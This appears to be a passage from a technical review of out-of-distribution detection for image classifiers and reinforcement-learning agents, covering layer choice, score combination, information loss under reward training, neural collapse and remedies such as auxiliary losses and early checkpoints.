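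Researchers also study which layers help a network perform well after a shift, but their results are not evidence about detection. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, trained simple classifiers on different layers of frozen networks and measured how accurately the classifiers labelled images from a changed distribution.

When the new classifiers trained on many changed images, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points across four datasets. In vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points across three datasets. Intermediate layers can also help when the classifiers train on no changed images, although Uselis and Oh still used some changed images to choose the layer.

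They suggest that intermediate layers do better because they are less sensitive to distribution shifts. This helps a classifier but could hurt a detector, which is the generalisation-detection dilemma. A layer can serve both purposes if it represents an image's subject and style in separate directions, because the classifier can then use the subject directions and the detector the style directions. High accuracy after a shift therefore doesn't show whether detection will be good or bad.

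### Combining layers

Different changes may appear in different layers, so a detector could use several layers at once. Wang's team fitted a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, to each of several layers and used the highest score. They argue that late layers can "overthink" simple anomalies that lower-level features would reveal, while complex anomalies need more abstract features.

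The table shows AUROCs for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. The middle column gives results for a rival method that uses a separate set of OOD images to pick one layer.

| OOD images | Output confidence | One chosen layer | Highest score across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 0.627 | 0.581 | 0.967 |
| Textures | 0.758 | 0.778 | 0.933 |
| House numbers | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.871 |
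| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | 0.771 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.730 | 0.751 | 0.725 |

The gains were largest for the simplest images and disappeared for complex scenes. The single layer was chosen using another set of scene images, and it did worse than the output on plain colours. Tuning on one kind of anomaly can therefore leave a detector weak against another. Some of the combined method's improvement may have come from training, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier together with its detectors.

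Taking the highest score across layers raises the false alarm rate. If each of six independent layers flags 5% of normal states, together they flag about 26%. To keep the total at 5%, each layer can flag only about 0.85%, which makes it less sensitive. Averaging the scores causes fewer false alarms but makes a change that appears in only one layer harder to detect.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that under normal conditions the scores from six layers are independent and Gaussian, and that a novelty raises the score by two standard deviations in either one layer or all six. Each rule below has a total false alarm rate of 5%.

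| Rule | Detection if one layer changes | Detection if all six change |
|---|---|---|
| Use one layer that changes | 64% | 64% |
| Take the highest of six scores | 38% | 92% |
| Average six scores | 20% | Over 99% |

If the builder used only one of the five layers that didn't change, the detection rate would be only 5%. Taking the highest score across layers protects against that mistake. Scores from real layers are correlated, so taking the highest would add fewer false alarms than in this example, and averaging would help less. The builder can account for this by calibrating the combined score on held-out games. The layers' scores also need a common scale, or the layer with the largest numbers will dominate the combined score.

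Using more layers doesn't always improve detection. When Guglielmo and Masana combined the energy scores of all layers, the best of three methods had an average AUROC of 0.85 for similar subjects and 0.89 for very different ones, both lower than the results from the output alone. The Mahalanobis version scored 0.99 on handwritten digits but only 0.66 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images.

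Meza De la Jara's team did better by combining three to six layers. Their method always includes the final layer and chooses the others without OOD examples. It computes the average score of each candidate combination on normal images and picks the combination whose scores are most concentrated. With one CLIP model, the average AUROC over four OOD sets rose from 0.899 to 0.934. A second model improved by a similar amount overall, but its AUROC on one set of scenes fell from 0.926 to 0.897. The best combinations also differed between training datasets.

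That selection rule could also favour a collapsed layer when applied to an agent, because the scores from such a layer are as concentrated as possible. The builder can prevent this by ruling out collapsed layers first.

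## The trade-off between general features and task performance

The case for building a detector from an early checkpoint or an early layer rests on an argument about what training for reward does to a network's features:

1. Training for reward favours features that help the agent choose actions.
2. It weakens or removes information that has no bearing on reward.
3. What is new about an OOD state often lies in that information.
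4. The features that serve performance best may therefore serve detection worst.

The argument is certainly right in the extreme case where the network has completely lost the relevant information. Otherwise, each step is open to doubt, and some work on image classifiers suggests the opposite conclusion.

### When two inputs give the same activations

A detector that uses only one layer computes its score as g(f(x)), where f(x) is that layer's activations. If two inputs x and x′ give identical activations, they get the same score whatever g is. This is true of the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance, Deep SVDD and a classifier trained on labelled examples of novelty.

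Suppose a layer in a self-driving car has three inputs and two outputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ describe the road, and x₃ measures smoke on the hillside. The outputs are

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The input (2, 1, 0) gives activations of (3, 1), and so does (2, 1, 5), although the second hillside is on fire.

If the layer keeps a faint trace of the smoke, a Mahalanobis detector can still use it when the trace has its own direction and PCA keeps that direction, but the trace is nearly useless when mixed into a stronger signal. Suppose the three inputs are independent in normal driving, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a smoke reading of 5 is five standard deviations from normal. If a third unit outputs 0.01x₃, the fire raises its activation by only 0.05, but the unit's normal standard deviation is 0.01, so the squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 25. If the network instead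 adds 0.01x₃ to h₁, which has a variance of about 2, the squared distance rises by only about 0.001.

Some information loss is unavoidable. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that a network with fewer outputs than inputs can't keep all inputs apart in proportion to their distance. The Pong network turns 28,224 pixel values into 256 penultimate activations. Around almost any screen it acts as a linear map, so there are at least 27,968 independent directions in which a small enough change to the pixels leaves all 256 activations unchanged. Whether this harms out-of-distribution detection depends on whether novelty lies in those directions.

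Image classifiers sometimes fail to learn features that their task doesn't require but that out-of-distribution detection needs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could pick out dogs. The detector's AUROC was only 0.537 because the network had learned no features that separated dogs from cats.

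They also estimated how much of the error any detector would make. They trained a linear classifier on labelled activations from both normal and OOD images, which an ordinary detector never has, and treated the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error. On a difficult set of new subjects, this gap was more than 0.05 even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might have done better, so the true loss of information could be smaller.

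### Does training for reward discard information?

The largest study of the features that agents learn is *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) at the University of Alberta. They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a 15 × 15 maze, then froze the layers up to one hidden layer and trained a new value network on top for each of 173 goal locations. By varying the type of unit and adding extra prediction tasks during training, they produced 150 sets of features, or 25,950 combinations of features and goals. Miahi's thesis, *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extends this work to more than 28,000 combinations.

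One of their six measures, diversity, is meant to be the opposite of specialisation. For each pair of states, let v be the difference between the estimated values and d the distance between the activations, each divided by its maximum over all pairs. Diversity is 1 minus the average of

min(v / (d + 0.01), 1).

If two states have similar values (v = 0.05) but distant activations (d = 0.49), the term is 0.1 and diversity is high. If their activations are also close (d = 0.04), the term is 1 and diversity is low. However, when two states have exactly equal values, the term is 0 even if their activations are identical, so diversity doesn't account for the extreme case in which a detector must fail.

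Standard units, like those in the Pong network, produced features with low to medium diversity. Many of these features worked well for goals close to the original one but worse than training from scratch for less similar goals. The team also tried a "fuzzy tiling" unit, which sorts its input into one of 20 bins and activates mainly the output for that bin. Every feature set from these units was more diverse than the most diverse standard set, and almost all of them helped with both similar and dissimilar goals. Both kinds of agent trained for the same reward, so specialisation depends on the architecture too.

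Two other results fit poorly with the idea that training on reward steadily removes general features from a network. The measures mostly levelled off at about the same time as the agent's performance. In three Atari games, training Rainbow, an extension of DQN, generally raised diversity above that of its randomly initialised network.

None of this measures out-of-distribution detection. The maze image showed where the agent was but not where the goal was, so all 173 tasks looked the same and a detector would have had no difference between them to detect.

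In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) found stronger signs of specialisation. They trained DQN agents on the default mode of four Atari games and tested them on the games' built-in variations. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the agents scored 31.4 in the default mode after 50 million frames of training, but only 0.2 and 0.1 in two modes with faster and heavier traffic. Scores in these two modes, measured at checkpoints every 500,000 frames, rose and then fell during training. In a third mode, where some cars change speed, the scores levelled off instead.

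They then regularised the training with dropout and a penalty on large weights. The table shows scores after 50 million frames of training in the default mode, and after another 50 million frames in a new mode, starting from the same weights.

| Game | Default mode, standard | Default mode, regularised | New mode, from standard weights | New mode, from regularised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 31.4 | 25.9 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
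| Hero | 9,034 | 6,506 | 497 | 4,105 |
| Breakout | 72.5 | 34.1 | 69.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders | 699 | 623 | 926 | 1,034 |

Regularised agents did worse on the task they trained for but were a better starting point for learning a new one. In Breakout the regularised agent was mostly just slower to learn and had nearly caught up by 100 million frames, but in Space Invaders it fell further behind. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation produces more general features. However, they retrained every layer, so the advantage could come from weights that were easier to adjust rather than from information the standard agent had lost.

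There is also a theoretical reason for good policies to drop some information. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² I / n),

where n is the number of training levels, D is a bound on the size of returns, and I is the information that the policy's features carry about which training level the agent is in. Cutting that information to a quarter halves the limit. A detector of new levels would probably need the same information.

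However, a theorem about which features would generalise well doesn't establish that training produces them. The reward doesn't penalise useless features. Suppose a unit in the penultimate layer responds to smoke, but all its weights to the output layer stay at zero. The training signal reaches the unit only through those weights, so it never changes the weights that feed the unit. The feature survives however long the agent trains, unless a penalty shrinks unused weights or changes in earlier layers disrupt it.

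Accounts of why networks discard information often assume a pressure to compress. Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that a classifier which recognises dogs by their heads may ignore their bodies, and so confidently label anything with a doglike head as a dog. They model training as maximising

I(D; Y) − β I(X; D),

where the first term is the information that the features D carry about the label Y, and the second is what they retain about the input X. Ordinary training contains no explicit second term, so whether it behaves this way is an empirical question. Garcin's team similarly define ideal features as the most compressed ones that still allow the best performance, but PPO doesn't reward compression.

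Training can teach a network to ignore only the things that vary during training. If backgrounds change from level to level, responding to them makes the agent's actions erratic, so training tends to suppress the response. If smoke never appears, the agent has no chance to learn to ignore it. Its response to smoke depends on its initial weights and on whichever features smoke happens to activate, as with the gridworld target that appeared where no target had been in training. The argument for a trade-off is therefore most convincing for unusual versions of things that varied in training without affecting the task, and weaker for entirely new things.

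### Ignoring harmless changes

Discarding information can make a detector more useful. Suppose a delivery robot works 1,000 shifts. In 100 of them the lighting is unlike anything in training, and in five others a wheel develops a fault. A detector that responds to both raises 105 alarms, only five of them for wheel faults. A detector that ignores lighting and catches four of the five faults raises four alarms, all for wheel faults.

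Li and colleagues measured a similar benefit in image classifiers. They limited the Mahalanobis distance to the principal components that best separated normal from OOD images, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed OOD images to find those components, and in one network, the 32 components that were best for one set of OOD images made detection significantly worse on two others.

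Training for reward also selects features, based on what affected reward in training. This works well when the same things matter after deployment, as they do when the lighting changes in a way the robot can handle. It fails when something that made no difference to reward in training later determines whether the agent succeeds, as with the misplaced coin.

### Neural collapse

Even if a network loses information, training may arrange what remains in a way that exposes outliers. When a classifier trains for long enough, its penultimate layer tends towards a regular pattern called neural collapse, which has four parts:

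- The activations for each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean, with the same angle between every pair and that angle as wide as possible.
- The output weights for each class line up with its mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between two class means is −1/(K − 1). The means are 120° apart for three classes and would be just over 93° apart for 18, the largest number of actions in an Atari game.

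Training pulls familiar inputs into these tight clusters but doesn't directly affect where new inputs go. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, found that new inputs tend to lie further from the direction of the output weights and closer to the origin. Their detector subtracts the overall mean from an input's activations, measures how well the result lines up with the weights for the predicted class, and adds a term for the overall size of the activations. For a classifier of animals and vehicles tested on house numbers, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.944 after 50 epochs, compared with 0.913 when the classifier's confidence was used as the score. The network was still far from full collapse, so the pattern becomes useful fairly early in training.

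In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared layers of a network called VGG17, using four sets of OOD images. More collapsed layers were better at detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse at providing features for classifying new subjects (−0.60). If this holds for agents, detection benefits from specialised features, and making features more general comes at its expense. The correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse, however, because later layers are usually more collapsed and also differ from early layers in other ways.

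Harun's team then built networks with separate features for detection and transfer. An added loss spreads out the activations of the main network, the encoder, to keep them general. After the encoder, two layers with fixed weights encourage collapse, and the detector uses their output. In the table, detection error is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. Transfer error is the error rate on new subjects. Both are averages over eight datasets.

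| Network | Detection error, standard → modified | Transfer error, standard → modified | Error on the original task, standard → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.9% → 65.1% | 49.5% → 41.9% | 12.2% → 12.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.4% → 69.7% | 49.4% → 47.7% | 15.4% → 16.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.2% → 83.2% | 52.7% → 52.6% | 31.8% → 32.0% |

Performance on the original task fell by less than one percentage point. But two of the standard networks did no better at detection than random guessing, which would accept 95% of OOD images, so much of the improvement may reflect that weak starting point. Collapse also doesn't explain every gain. In ViT-Tiny, detection improved even though three of the four measures showed weaker collapse in the modified network than in the standard one.

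In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) suggest that results on collapse vary because the best score depends on how collapsed the network is. Scores that use class means or the boundaries between classes did better in more collapsed networks, while scores that use gradients or the overall shape of the normal data did better in less collapsed ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a simple model on one type of network to choose detectors based on eight measures of collapse, then applied it to another type. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, this reduced the shortfall from the best available detector by 55–80%, and it required no OOD data from the new network. The approach might also suit agents, for which OOD examples are equally scarce.

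Tight clusters of activations help detection only if new inputs fall outside them, which was not true of the dogs that a classifier confused with cats. If a policy's activations collapsed completely and the policy also generalised perfectly, new states would be undetectable because their activations would fall inside the existing clusters. The ideal assembly-line policy, with only two internal states, would have this problem.

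It is also unclear how often agents develop this pattern. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for it in policy networks, with actions in place of classes. It appeared in a small gridworld where the agent had explored every state, each action was best in the same number of states, and all states were equally common. It also appeared in a driving game, but not in Breakout or Pong. For those two games they could check only the output weights, because there were too many possible states to average the activations.

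Real agents use some actions far more than others, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that class imbalance can make the output weights of rare classes merge. An agent's rarely used actions might share a cluster for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues also found that fixing the output weights in the equal-angle pattern led to higher rewards. Collapse therefore seems compatible with good performance, although Zhou and colleagues did not test detection.

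Policies trained by imitation learning show related patterns. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (Qi, Yin and Yang, 2024) found that the image features of a lunar lander policy clustered by action. In pushing or stacking tasks, the features clustered by the object's position relative to its target.

Collapse could harm detection more in value networks, which predict numbers, than in classifiers. According to *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), the last-layer activations of networks that predict n numbers tend to collapse into n dimensions. A value network predicts one number, so full collapse would leave its activations on a single line. A detector could easily spot a new state whose activations fell off the line, but not one whose activations fell on the line among those of familiar states. *Geometric Analysis of Neural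 Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) finds that this kind of collapse is associated with higher error on new data, whereas collapse in classifiers is usually beneficial. The value network that predicts returns best may therefore be one that hasn't collapsed.

### Ways to keep features for both purposes

An auxiliary loss gives the network an extra task during training, such as predicting the next state, so that it keeps information it doesn't need to earn reward. In the Alberta maze, reconstructing the input was one of the two least useful tasks for transfer, even though a network must encode whatever it reconstructs. Reconstruction also gives little weight to small objects, since a 5 × 5 pixel object covers only 0.6% of a 64 × 64 image. No task was reliably good. Predicting future activations produced some of the best features with fuzzy tiling units and some of the worst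 with standard units.

The experiments by Garcin's team on Procgen games come closest to demonstrating a trade-off in agents. One auxiliary loss, MICo, spaces out states according to differences in their value. Applying it to the policy network mostly increased the information in the features about the level, the value and the next state, but generally reduced performance. Predicting the environment's dynamics usually reduced all three kinds of information, but tended to improve performance in two of the three algorithms tested. Nobody has tested whether the more informative features make a better detector.

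Another option is to constrain the network so that different inputs can't end up with the same features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a condition that requires

K₁ d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K₂ d(x, x′)

for all pairs of inputs, where d is a distance and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower limit rules out identical activations. But no network that shrinks its input can satisfy it everywhere, and the 2021 analysis of convolutional networks guarantees only that certain layers preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs. Blurring could erase a coin. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a suitable distance between complex inputs is hard to choose. In pixels, a harmless change of background is a much larger change than a misplaced coin.

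Developers can also train the network to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers. In tests by Li's team, this improved detection of most new subjects but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar subjects with an altered appearance. The equivalent in an agent would be a policy that is uncertain which action to take in conditions it could otherwise have handled.

Using a separate encoder leaves the policy unchanged. Zhao and Cao train a second network to recognise the same classes from features unlike those of the first, then combine the two. In the dog example, the second network might learn to use the dog's body. They report better detection than earlier methods, but their method requires training and running a second network of the same size. In an agent, the encoder could instead learn to predict the next observation, which requires no labels.

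In three sets of results from Mittag and colleagues, prediction errors had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for the Mahalanobis distance on observations. It is still unclear how much a separate encoder improves on the policy's own features.

A separate encoder can also miss out-of-distribution inputs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that a detector trained without labels must fail if what it learns is independent of the labels that define what is normal. For example, an encoder that learned only about scenery could not detect a new kind of obstacle. Modeling normal data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection. When Li's team made a Gaussian model of a classifier's activations fit normal images less well, detection steadily improved.

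A detector that uses the raw observation as well as the activations can distinguish inputs that produce identical activations, provided the change is visible in the observation. This adds little computation if the score is simple, but it also exposes the detector to every harmless variation that the policy has learned to ignore. The evidence is mixed. In YRC-Bench, helpers that learned from reward in the test conditions usually did best with raw observations, but in CoinRun, Deep SVDD worked better on activations than on images.

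Adding scores together may not improve detection much either. Li's team added a classifier's Mahalanobis score to its confidence score, which helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on two other image sets. However, both scores are computed from the same activations, so combining them added no new information, whereas including a raw observation would.

Keeping the two scores separate may be more useful than adding them. If the observation looks unusual but the activations look normal, the scene has changed without affecting the policy's features. The system could report this to a person without stopping the agent, just as Müller and colleagues want a car to drive past a forest fire and still raise the alarm.

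Saving an early checkpoint is the remedy that needs the fewest resources. The Pong network's roughly 677,000 weights take up 2.7 megabytes, and using an old copy adds only one pass through the network at each step. The evidence that it helps is indirect and mixed. The Freeway agents played the busier modes best partway through training, which suggests that their features were less specialised then. But the Alberta measures of specialisation changed little after performance levelled off, and the work on neural collapse suggests that less specialised features can be worse for detection. An early checkpoint was also trained on the same reward as the finished agent, so at best it has lost less of the same information. An encoder trained on a different task can learn things that the reward never favoured.
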